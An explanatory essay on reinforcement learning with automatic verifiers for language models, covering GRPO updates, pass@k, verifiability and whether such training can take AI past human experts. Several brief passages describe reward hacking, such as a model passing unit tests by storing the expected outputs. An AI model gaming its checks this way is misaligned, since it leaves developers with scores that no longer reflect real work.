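# Automatic verifiers and the limits of reinforcement learning beyond human knowledge

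## What a verifier is and how reinforcement learning learns from one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer program, called a *verifier*, can do the scoring. A verifier rewards any attempt that works, whether or not a person would have thought of it, so this kind of training can make a model more capable than the people who made it. How much more capable is disputed. One view is that the improvement is limited to tasks that can be scored automatically, so better-than-human judgment in strategy, forecasting or ethics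 would have to come from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from human text.

### Pretraining

That earlier stage is *pretraining*. Developers collect a very large body of mostly human writing, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability that a model gives to a text $s$ as a product over its tokens:

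$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, the model's internal numbers, to make this probability as high as possible on the collected text. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. The result is called the *base model*.

In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. If the next document is a confused student's homework, the model scores best by predicting the student's mistakes.

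Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by imitation, now by predicting good answers that people wrote for the purpose. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe models that copy human reasoning as "inherently capped" by the examples. For that reason, they skipped supervised fine-tuning when they trained R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

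### Where the score comes from

The older source of reward is human preference. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit a *reward model* to those choices. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The standard assumption is that the chance of someone preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

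$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

With a gap of 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, and with a gap of 1, the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody reads. But it only estimates what annotators would pick, so an answer that is better in a way they would miss doesn't get a higher score. The model being trained can also exploit errors in the estimate. Liu and colleagues explain that, to limit this, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty).

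A reward model is one kind of *learned judge*, a model trained or prompted to score answers where no exact check exists. A reward model can also learn from another model's judgments. To make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more helpful in general, Guo and colleagues had the earlier DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair in shuffled order. They then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They used rewards of this sort only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the scorer's designers wanted.

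*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a candidate solution and returns 1 or 0. It does not estimate anyone's taste. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title) gives two examples. In one, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. A line of code extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the other, the model writes a function to compute Fibonacci numbers, and the computer runs it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. Training on such scores is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars) also counts formal validation, such as checking mathematical proofs, as a usable signal.

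Lambert's first check is an answer key, which exists only because somebody has already solved the problem. His second, the tests, is a rule for recognising a solution, so it can pass a program that nobody has ever written. Lambert recalls that the group behind the term RLVR first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", a name that fits the answer key better than the tests. He and colleagues draw on the same difference between solving a problem and recognising a solution when they point out that a Sudoku grid can be hard to fill in but is straightforward to check.

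*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, sorts training methods by what they teach: demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste, and verifiers teach judgment. "Judgment" is too strong a word here, since a unit test rewards code for passing the test. Much of the dispute is about whether training on enough such tests produces judgment in any wider sense.

### One update, step by step

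The workhorse among update rules is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The usual method before it trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several answers to the same question with one another. Shao and colleagues scored the answers with a learned reward model; for R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues put verifiers in its place. One update runs as follows:

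1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer its *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
5. It nudges the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

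Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Other splits of the group work out like this:

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
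|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

(In the top and bottom rows the formula gives 0/0, and in practice the update is zero.)

A lone success gets a strong push upward. The standard deviation also turns out to be more than a rescaling. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update from one group is exactly

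$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of right answers, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the right answers likelier, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. So the second column of the table is also the strength of the update. It peaks when the group splits evenly. (The proof covers the first step after sampling and sets aside two standard brakes, the KL penalty and a cap on how much any one update can change an answer's probability.)

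The division in step 4 is optional, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. In the example, each of the two right answers would then get +0.75 and each of the six wrong ones −0.25. Dividing shifts weight toward very hard and very easy questions. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps.

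The reward here depends only on the final result, which makes this *outcome-based* reinforcement learning, and every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a right answer contains a blunder that the model later corrects, the blunder becomes more probable along with the rest of the answer. If a wrong answer has nine good steps and one bad one, all ten become less probable. Training needs many attempts to favor the good steps, which appear more often in answers that pass. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than 5 million scored answers.

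### When every attempt fails

If all 8 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the model does not change. It also does not change when all 8 are right, but then there is little left to learn. Bay and Yearick give the chance that all rewards in a group are equal as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success probability and $G$ is the group size. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, this chance is $0.999^8 \approx 99.2\%$ for groups of 8 (the other term is negligible), so fewer than 1% of groups contain a success to reinforce. Groups of 64 would raise that share only to about 6% and require eight times as many attempts per group.

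Such cases are common in real problem sets. Using published results for 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 attempts by the model Llama-3.1-8B, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of problems would produce no update at a group size of 8. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still lists groups that produce no update among GRPO's known weaknesses, and identifies groups in which every attempt is wrong as the most common kind. *POPE* (2026) reports that, on a set of problems chosen for difficulty, long training of a small model reached any reward on only about 6%. Standard methods for making the model's wording more varied did about as badly and destabilised the training.

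Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, built a clean case. Their task shows the model a star-shaped network, with paths running out from a centre, and asks for the path that ends at a given point. With ten paths of ten nodes each, a small model never produced a correct answer. Plain reinforcement learning left it at zero, and so did three more elaborate methods. Two of these give credit for intermediate steps, but they work out the credit by completing the answer many times from each step and counting successes. When every completion fails, that count is zero as well. (Borrowing completions from a stronger model did produce a signal, and the training still failed.)

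Adding easier networks, with five paths of five nodes, to the training set in equal proportion enabled the model to solve the hard version too, with no change to the algorithm. Two other kinds of easy network did not help with the hard task. Networks with two paths of five nodes led the model to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, and networks with five paths of two nodes led it to look the answer up directly.

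### Eliciting a skill and learning one

*Elicitation* means getting a model to use a skill it already has. If a base model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts and the trained model solves it in 8 of 8, it is natural to call the change elicitation, because the base model already had the method and training made it reliable. Lambert describes RLVR similarly, as turning behaviour that sometimes works in the base model into robust behaviour. The arithmetic above supports this description, because each upward push acts on an answer the model has just produced on its own.

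Each small update changes which answers the model is likely to produce next, and after thousands of updates it may regularly write things that the base model would almost never have written. The star networks seem to be an example of this kind of learning, at least on the hard version.

However, the two are hard to distinguish. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible string of text, including correct proofs of unsolved problems, so "already has the skill" can only mean that the skill shows up within a practical number of attempts. Eight attempts are too few to test this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem can be solvable within 256 attempts and still show no success in the 8 attempts sampled during training. Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is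 correct, using a high $k$.

### What "beyond human" can mean

Claims that a system exceeds human knowledge conflate three achievements. The weakest is doing better than a typical person. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues compared this with the average human competitor's score, which it clearly exceeded. The people who wrote the exam already knew every answer, so R1-Zero's answers added nothing to human knowledge.

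Doing better than the best expert is a higher standard, and chess programs have met it for decades. They choose better moves than the world champion, and the rules of the game determine who won.

A system can also find a result that nobody knew. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed packing, so nobody needs to know the best one beforehand. AlphaEvolve uses the verifier to search for solutions to one problem at a time, which Wei likens to deliberate overfitting. This search can succeed without improving the system's general mathematical ability.

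With an answer key, training can make a model faster and more reliable than any expert on problems that people have already solved. Confirming a result that no one had before requires a rule for recognising a correct solution without an answer key. A claim of better-than-human judgment in strategy or ethics is mostly a claim that the model beats experts, and it requires some way to tell that the model's judgment was better.

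### Degrees of verifiability

Verifiability is usually a matter of degree. Wei proposes five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb drawn from the history of AI benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. Wei partly acknowledges a selection effect in that record, since a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular.

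Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a program confirms that every step follows from the last. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't capture what the mathematician meant. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Lean proofs and unit tests for code as places where people already use machines to check a model's work. Tests give a weaker guarantee because they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. For example, a program that simply stored the three outputs in Lambert's Fibonacci example would pass.

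For tasks lower on the scale, checking an answer can take more work than producing it. Wei observes that verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. His other example is a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose and years to test on a population. Matters of opinion are at the bottom. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, excludes the beauty of a poem or a painting from his scheme because he sees no objective standard to check it against.

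Preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good test suite lets people check code without reading it. He and colleagues automated part of this preparation by having a language model write 418 small reasoning environments, each with its own problem generator and verifier, but they first removed topics that did not suit rule-based checking.

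An *unverifiable domain* is a field in which no automatic procedure can determine quickly and with few resources whether an answer is good. Forecasts are hard to verify mainly because outcomes arrive slowly and are noisy. Everyone will eventually agree on who won an election, but one result is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was a good estimate. Strategy has the same problems, and also nobody observes how the rejected plan would have turned out. Ethics lacks the first of Wei's properties, because people disagree about what a good answer is.

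## The case that automatic checks mark where AI passes human experts

According to the thesis, AI's lead over human experts will end at roughly the point where automatic scoring ends. The argument has five steps:

1. A model that learns by imitating people is anchored to how well people perform.
2. A model that learns from human ratings gets reward only for quality that the raters can recognise.
3. A verifier has neither limit, because it scores whether an attempt works.
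4. So outcome-based reinforcement learning can carry a model past the best experts wherever a verifier exists.
5. Where no verifier exists, any better-than-expert judgment has to come from pretraining.

The second and third steps are close to strict. A reward model scores a brilliant plan no higher than a merely good one if annotators can't tell them apart. It can be worse than that. If the weaker plan reads better and 60% of annotators choose it, then by the preference formula the scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ in its favour, and training moves the model toward the weaker plan. Still, the limit is on what raters can recognise, and people often recognise work that they could not have produced. Most listeners can hear that one pianist is better than another. So ratings can take a model beyond its raters' own ability, up to the point where the raters stop noticing the difference.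 (The model may also pick up a more general skill from the ratings than the raters had in mind, which the second step doesn't rule out.)

The third step follows from the definition of a verifier. But people write the verifiers, and training will reward any incorrect output that a faulty one accepts.

The first step is plausible but unproven. Pretraining teaches a model to write as people write, but a model trained on all of medicine and statistics may contain knowledge that no single author had. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes a weaker claim in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He expects progress to slow, though not necessarily to stop, near the top of the human range, where the model runs out of better techniques to copy, much as a country grows more slowly once it has caught up with the richest ones.

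The fourth step includes the word "can" because the model has to succeed sometimes, or it has nothing to learn from, and making many attempts has to be practical. The fifth step is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. That list omits skill that carries over from checkable tasks to others, and new checks that people might build for fields that lack them.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's requirements

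The first half of Wei's verifier's law is that training AI on a task gets easier as checking the task does. The second half is bolder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He expects this within a few years for solvable problems that meet all five of his conditions. One condition is a score that ranks solutions. Most benchmarks only pass or fail each answer, but he notes that averaging over many questions gives a graded score.

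He attributes this to the speed of learning. A neural network improves through small corrections, and when the conditions hold, a training run can make a great many of them, each guided by a clear signal. He thinks fast iteration also explains why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI far smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

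Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar rule by asking how far an AI system can practise a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). The environment has to be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. The first two conditions concern practice, whereas Wei's all concern scoring and checking. This makes Karpathy's rule more demanding, because a task can have an excellent scoring method and still be nearly impossible to practise.

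In a longer excerpt in the blog post *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), Karpathy says AI might still learn tasks that fail the test through generalization ("fingers crossed") or through weaker means such as imitation. This claim is weaker than the thesis, because the fifth step rules out generalization, while Karpathy only declines to count on it.

The same post excerpts Karpathy's review of 2025. He argues that developers can train on verifiable rewards for much longer than on human ratings because verifiable rewards are impossible to game. "Impossible" is too strong, since a program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs. The long training runs used computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining, and he credits them with most of that year's progress. He also lost trust in benchmarks. Nearly every benchmark is a verifiable task, so developers can train on similar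 tasks, and a rising score is then little evidence of ability on less similar ones.

### Older roots of the argument

The AI safety researcher Christiano illustrated this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019) with an imaginary voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants can't do that by trial and error. Christiano gives other such pairs, including reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score well.

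In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought listed multi-decade forecasting, governance, institutional planning and AI alignment research as tasks for which gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It considered it much easier to exceed human ability at predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead than 30 years ahead.

Christiano and Ought both saw understanding why something works as the alternative to trial and error. Neither concluded that better judgment would have to come from pretraining. One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't find a working design through repeated launches, but they expected the telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts. People, at least, can reach reliable judgments about things they have never been able to practise. A defender of the fifth step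 has to explain why a trained model could not do the same.

### Games

The first clear cases of a system passing experts this way came from games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. It began with random moves and played against itself, using a neural network to guide its search ahead at each turn. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of the game, which improved later searches. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

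The rules of Go let the program play millions of games easily and determined who won each one. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in rules, as Ought notes, but it still trained on a reward for winning.

These skills were narrow. In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord recalls that training DeepMind's system on one Atari video game usually interfered with learning another, and that DeepMind's superhuman Go player could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. But neither system was pretrained on text, so this is weak evidence about how narrow a language model's skills would be.

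### Three results from 2026 and how people checked them

Language models began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. The easiest of these results to check is the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained with one of Anthropic's models, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. The Jacobian determinant of a map defined by polynomials measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Mathematicians can check a counterexample without knowing how the model found it, by using a computer algebra program to expand the determinant and confirm that everything except a constant cancels. The program then confirms that two different points land in the same place, so nothing can undo the map.

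The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the accepted conjecture with an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Dwarkesh Patel discusses the result with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. Patel points out that the reasoning OpenAI released contains no Lean code. Sanderson adds that a person still had to read and approve the result, so the check depended on expert reading.

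The third result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations in three dimensions can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents did the work, running on a model that is not available to the public. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents had a proof after about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

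In the unit distance and Navier–Stokes cases, formal checking either played no part in the discovery or came after it. If verifiers made these results possible, they probably did so during training, about which the laboratories disclose very little. OpenAI published the number of messages its agents sent, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports only one description of the model, as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Edwards (2026) writes in *There's a math mystery that's been unsolved for 80 years* that the unit distance model had no special training for mathematics, which leaves open how much mathematics its general training included.

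Ord notes that the major laboratories don't usually publish even the length of the attempts in their training runs. DeepSeek has been more open. Besides R1-Zero, which learned from verifiers, Patel mentions a DeepSeek mathematics model that learned to write proofs in ordinary language. A learned judge marked the proofs and a second model checked the marking, which is quite different from using a verifier in the strict sense. It is reasonable to infer that verifiers produced the mathematics of 2026, but outsiders can't confirm this from what the companies have published.

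### Proofs have moved faster than questions and theories

Mathematics also allows a comparison within a single field, because only part of the work is easy to check. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), Ord ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof. He finds very little evidence that AI systems can do either. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel agrees that progress has been uneven, with counterexamples coming faster than new theories.

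Ord argues that a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would still get almost nowhere by going through statements one at a time. A line of text with 80 places, each holding any of 100 symbols, can be written in $10^{160}$ ways. If only one in $10^{60}$ of these lines is a meaningful statement, $10^{100}$ remain, and at a microsecond each they would take $10^{94}$ seconds, while the universe is only about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. A program that could rate how interesting a question is would have the same trouble, since it too would have to look at the questions one by one. Human mathematicians somehow find good questions while generating at most a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

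Ord also notes that a yes-or-no question and its one-bit answer together make a complete proposition, so the question already contains all but one of the proposition's bits. When the task is to find a proof, the answer is longer and the question contains a smaller share of the information. Ord knows of no good benchmark for the skill of posing questions, and therefore of no verifiable reward for training it. He accepts that models may have gained this skill as a by-product of pretraining or of learning to prove theorems.

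The value of a new field is even harder to score. Patel suggests to Sanderson that verifying the worth of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, would have taken a hundred years. In Sanderson's account, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of degree two, three and four, and spent centuries looking for one for degree five. Lagrange thought to study what happens to an expression when its variables trade places, but he did not solve the problem this way. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula exists. Galois, still a teenager, saw that the real subject was the symmetries behind the formulas, but his papers were rejected. Liouville saw value in his notes about twenty years later, and about twenty years after that, Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. In the twentieth century, physicists used it to predict quarks.

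A verifier that rewarded a proof about degree-five equations would have given Abel the full score. Galois's later work would have received the same score at best, and Sanderson finds it tricky even to say which problem Galois solved. Galois's version was better because of what other people later did with it, which no check could have measured at the time.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, the mathematician Terence Tao takes a similar view of science in general. He says nobody can grade an idea in isolation, because whether it is fruitful depends on what happens later, and partly on which ideas a culture happens to adopt. He doubts that reinforcement learning will ever apply to such ideas as it does to more local problems. His example is Copernicus, whose sun-centred model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler improved it, so a verifier that scored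 predictions before then would have given Ptolemy's model the higher score.

A century is the extreme case, and Sanderson points out that people could feel right away that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory. The comparison is also flawed because, if nobody can measure the quality of questions, nobody can easily tell whether AI's questions are improving. Ord concedes that there is little evidence either way. Sanderson expects progress to show up as a change of tone among mathematicians, who would start to say that a conversation with a model had helped them choose what to work on. The record so far is consistent with models being bad at asking questions or getting better at it without much notice.

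Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point. He argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so that inability may matter less than it seems to, especially in fields such as AI research that value results more than understanding.

### Other explanations for the record

Mathematics and programming both have good automatic checks, but they also have a huge written record that the models draw on. Tao said in early 2026 that almost all the Erdős problems AI had solved by then had practically no literature of their own, and that the typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Sanderson describes a more prominent case, Erdős problem 1196, where the key was to bring in a random process from probability theory. These solutions depended on knowledge of several fields, which must come largely from pretraining.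 A check then confirmed which combination worked, so the written record and the checks both help explain AI's success on problems like these.

Data is also at issue in the Navier–Stokes case. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had made unpublished progress on the problem with Alpöge, partly using OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he asked OpenAI employees whether their model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. If it had, unpublished human work would explain part of the result.

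Mathematical problems are also self-contained. A model doesn't have to gather facts, wait for events or win anyone's cooperation, as it would in business or politics. This alone could explain much of the difference between mathematics and forecasting.

The comparison within mathematics helps to separate these explanations. Posing a question and proving a theorem draw on much the same papers, and both are work with symbols, so neither abundant data nor self-containment readily explains why proofs have run ahead. (The control isn't perfect. Journals print theorems, and seldom the questions that an author considered and dropped.)

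In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy wrote that coding models have progressed dramatically because their work is verifiable and because businesses pay well for it, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to improving it. Few businesses buy proofs, but AI companies also want publicity. Sanderson remarks that a solved problem makes a headline, while "everyone thinks it's a good conjecture" does not. Part of the advantage of checkable work may therefore be that it attracts more effort.

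Search at answer time is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, or 13 million per agent if all 10,000 took part. Tao had argued earlier in the year that successes of this kind come from running AI at large scale and selecting the successful results. He put the success rate at perhaps 1% or 2% per problem when researchers ran AI tools systematically over many problems. Later results have overtaken his figures, but they still illustrate the mechanism. At 2%, a sweep of 1,100 problems would give 22 solutions, which someone would then have to distinguish from 1,078 failures.

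So search needs a checker too. On this explanation, the checker matters both when people train the model and when they use it, and automatic checks still mark where AI passes human experts. But AI's abilities in the areas with such checks look different. A system that is right 2% of the time can still surpass every expert if a machine rejects the other 98% of its answers. Someone who asks the same system for advice on strategy gets a single answer, with no way of knowing whether it is right.

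### Why a good check is not enough

Some tasks have a perfect check but remain out of reach. One is factoring a 617-digit number that is the product of two 309-digit primes. A computer can test a proposed factor with one division, in far less than a second, but finding a factor is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet relies on that difficulty.

A model can't learn this task by reinforcement learning, because a random guess among primes of the right length succeeds less than once in $10^{305}$ tries. Every attempt earns 0, so the model never changes. Even a number that differs from the true factor by 2 earns 0. Easier examples fixed training on the star-shaped networks that Prakash and Buvanesh used. But with factoring, training on small numbers would probably lead the model to a method such as trying each possible divisor in turn, which is correct but would take far longer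 than the age of the universe on numbers this large.

Wei's proviso that a task be "possible to solve" may be meant for such cases. But factoring is possible in the plain sense, because trial division always finishes eventually. If the proviso means "possible with a practical amount of computing", the law becomes harder to refute but less informative, since any checkable task that AI fails at can then count as impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

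Equally checkable tasks can also differ greatly in difficulty. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Sanderson says it missed a gold medal because two of that year's problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which was much harder for it. Both subjects have definite right answers, so verifiability can't explain the gap.

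Patel adds that practice has to be easy to run and repeat, a property he calls grindability. His example is getting an AI system to use websites. A developer can easily verify that a parcel is on its way or that a booking exists, yet progress has been slow. The developer can't run a thousand copies of the same purchase on Amazon, because the site blocks automated visitors, and building replicas of websites takes a lot of labour. With code, a developer can freeze a project at one moment, make hundreds of identical copies and have the model try to add the same feature in each.

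Identical copies also make it clear what caused a success. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, which is fair because every answer in the group responds to the same question. Two shops that open in different months face different customers and competitors, so a gap in their profits is poor evidence about which plan was better. Ought imagined a MuZero-style business adviser that trains on the returns from trades, product launches and hiring decisions. These all have measurable results, but a company can't repeat the same hire a thousand times under the same conditions.

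Patel's grindability amounts to Karpathy's first two requirements, resettable and efficient. Requiring it means AI can pass experts by this route in fewer areas than those where answers can be checked. A defender of the thesis can accept this without giving up much, since strategy is neither grindable nor checkable.

### How much a model can learn from a score

Even under good conditions, a right-or-wrong score carries very little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord starts his estimate with pretraining, where the model can learn from every token. Each token provides at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Much of any text is predictable, so he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he divides the capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, by its roughly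 $10^{13}$ training tokens and again gets 3.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% it is only 0.08. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by an early reasoning model, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that an attempt might run to a million tokens, and the limit falls to a millionth of a bit. Overall, he puts the loss of efficiency relative to pretraining at a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

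Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills because models learn only a few bits of information per task. Pretraining taught them about Ming dynasty politics and fashion advice without anyone aiming for either, but a few bits per task can teach little about subjects that nobody targeted. If he is right, his estimate supports the fifth step, because training with verifiers would do little to improve a model's judgment in fields without them.

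His numbers are upper limits, however, and he cautions that a model may not absorb all the available information and that partial credit could raise the limits. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether a solution works nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board almost never does.

R1-Zero's training suggests how much this last point matters. At one bit each, its 5.3 million right-or-wrong results come to at most 0.67 megabytes. By the same reckoning, pretraining on the scale of GPT-4 supplies nearly 4 terabytes. Yet R1-Zero's score on the mathematics contest rose about fivefold during its training on these results. A signal this small could hardly have taught the model much mathematics from scratch, and some researchers suspect that it mostly brought out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

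## The objection that reinforcement learning only elicits what pretraining put in

According to the thesis, better-than-expert ability comes from verifiers in mathematics and code, and could come only from pretraining elsewhere. If reinforcement learning merely brings out what pretraining put in, that contrast fails, because pretraining would be the source in both cases. The fourth step of the argument would then be wrong about what verifiers did. The fifth step would look more hopeful, though, because if pretraining had already put better-than-expert mathematics into a model, it might also have put in better-than-expert judgment about strategy.

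Verifiers would still be useful for picking out good attempts, so a defender of the thesis could fall back on a weaker claim, that automatic checks mark where people can reliably bring out a model's best work. (Other ways exist. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can do better than its supervisor.)

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers test the objection with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

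$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $k=1$, pass@$k$ is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, its average over a set of problems approaches the share that the model can solve at all. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise and pass@$k$ at large $k$ should stay the same.

It can even fall. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning lifts one problem to 90% and drops the other to 0, perhaps because it made one style of answer dominant and the second problem needed a different style. The averages over the two problems are then:

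| Attempts allowed | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is 45 times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve half of the problems the base model could. A test limited to 16 attempts would show only the improvement.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ answers and counting the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ of those answers that include at least one correct answer, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If one of 256 answers is correct, the estimate of pass@128 is exactly 50%.

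### Base models catch up

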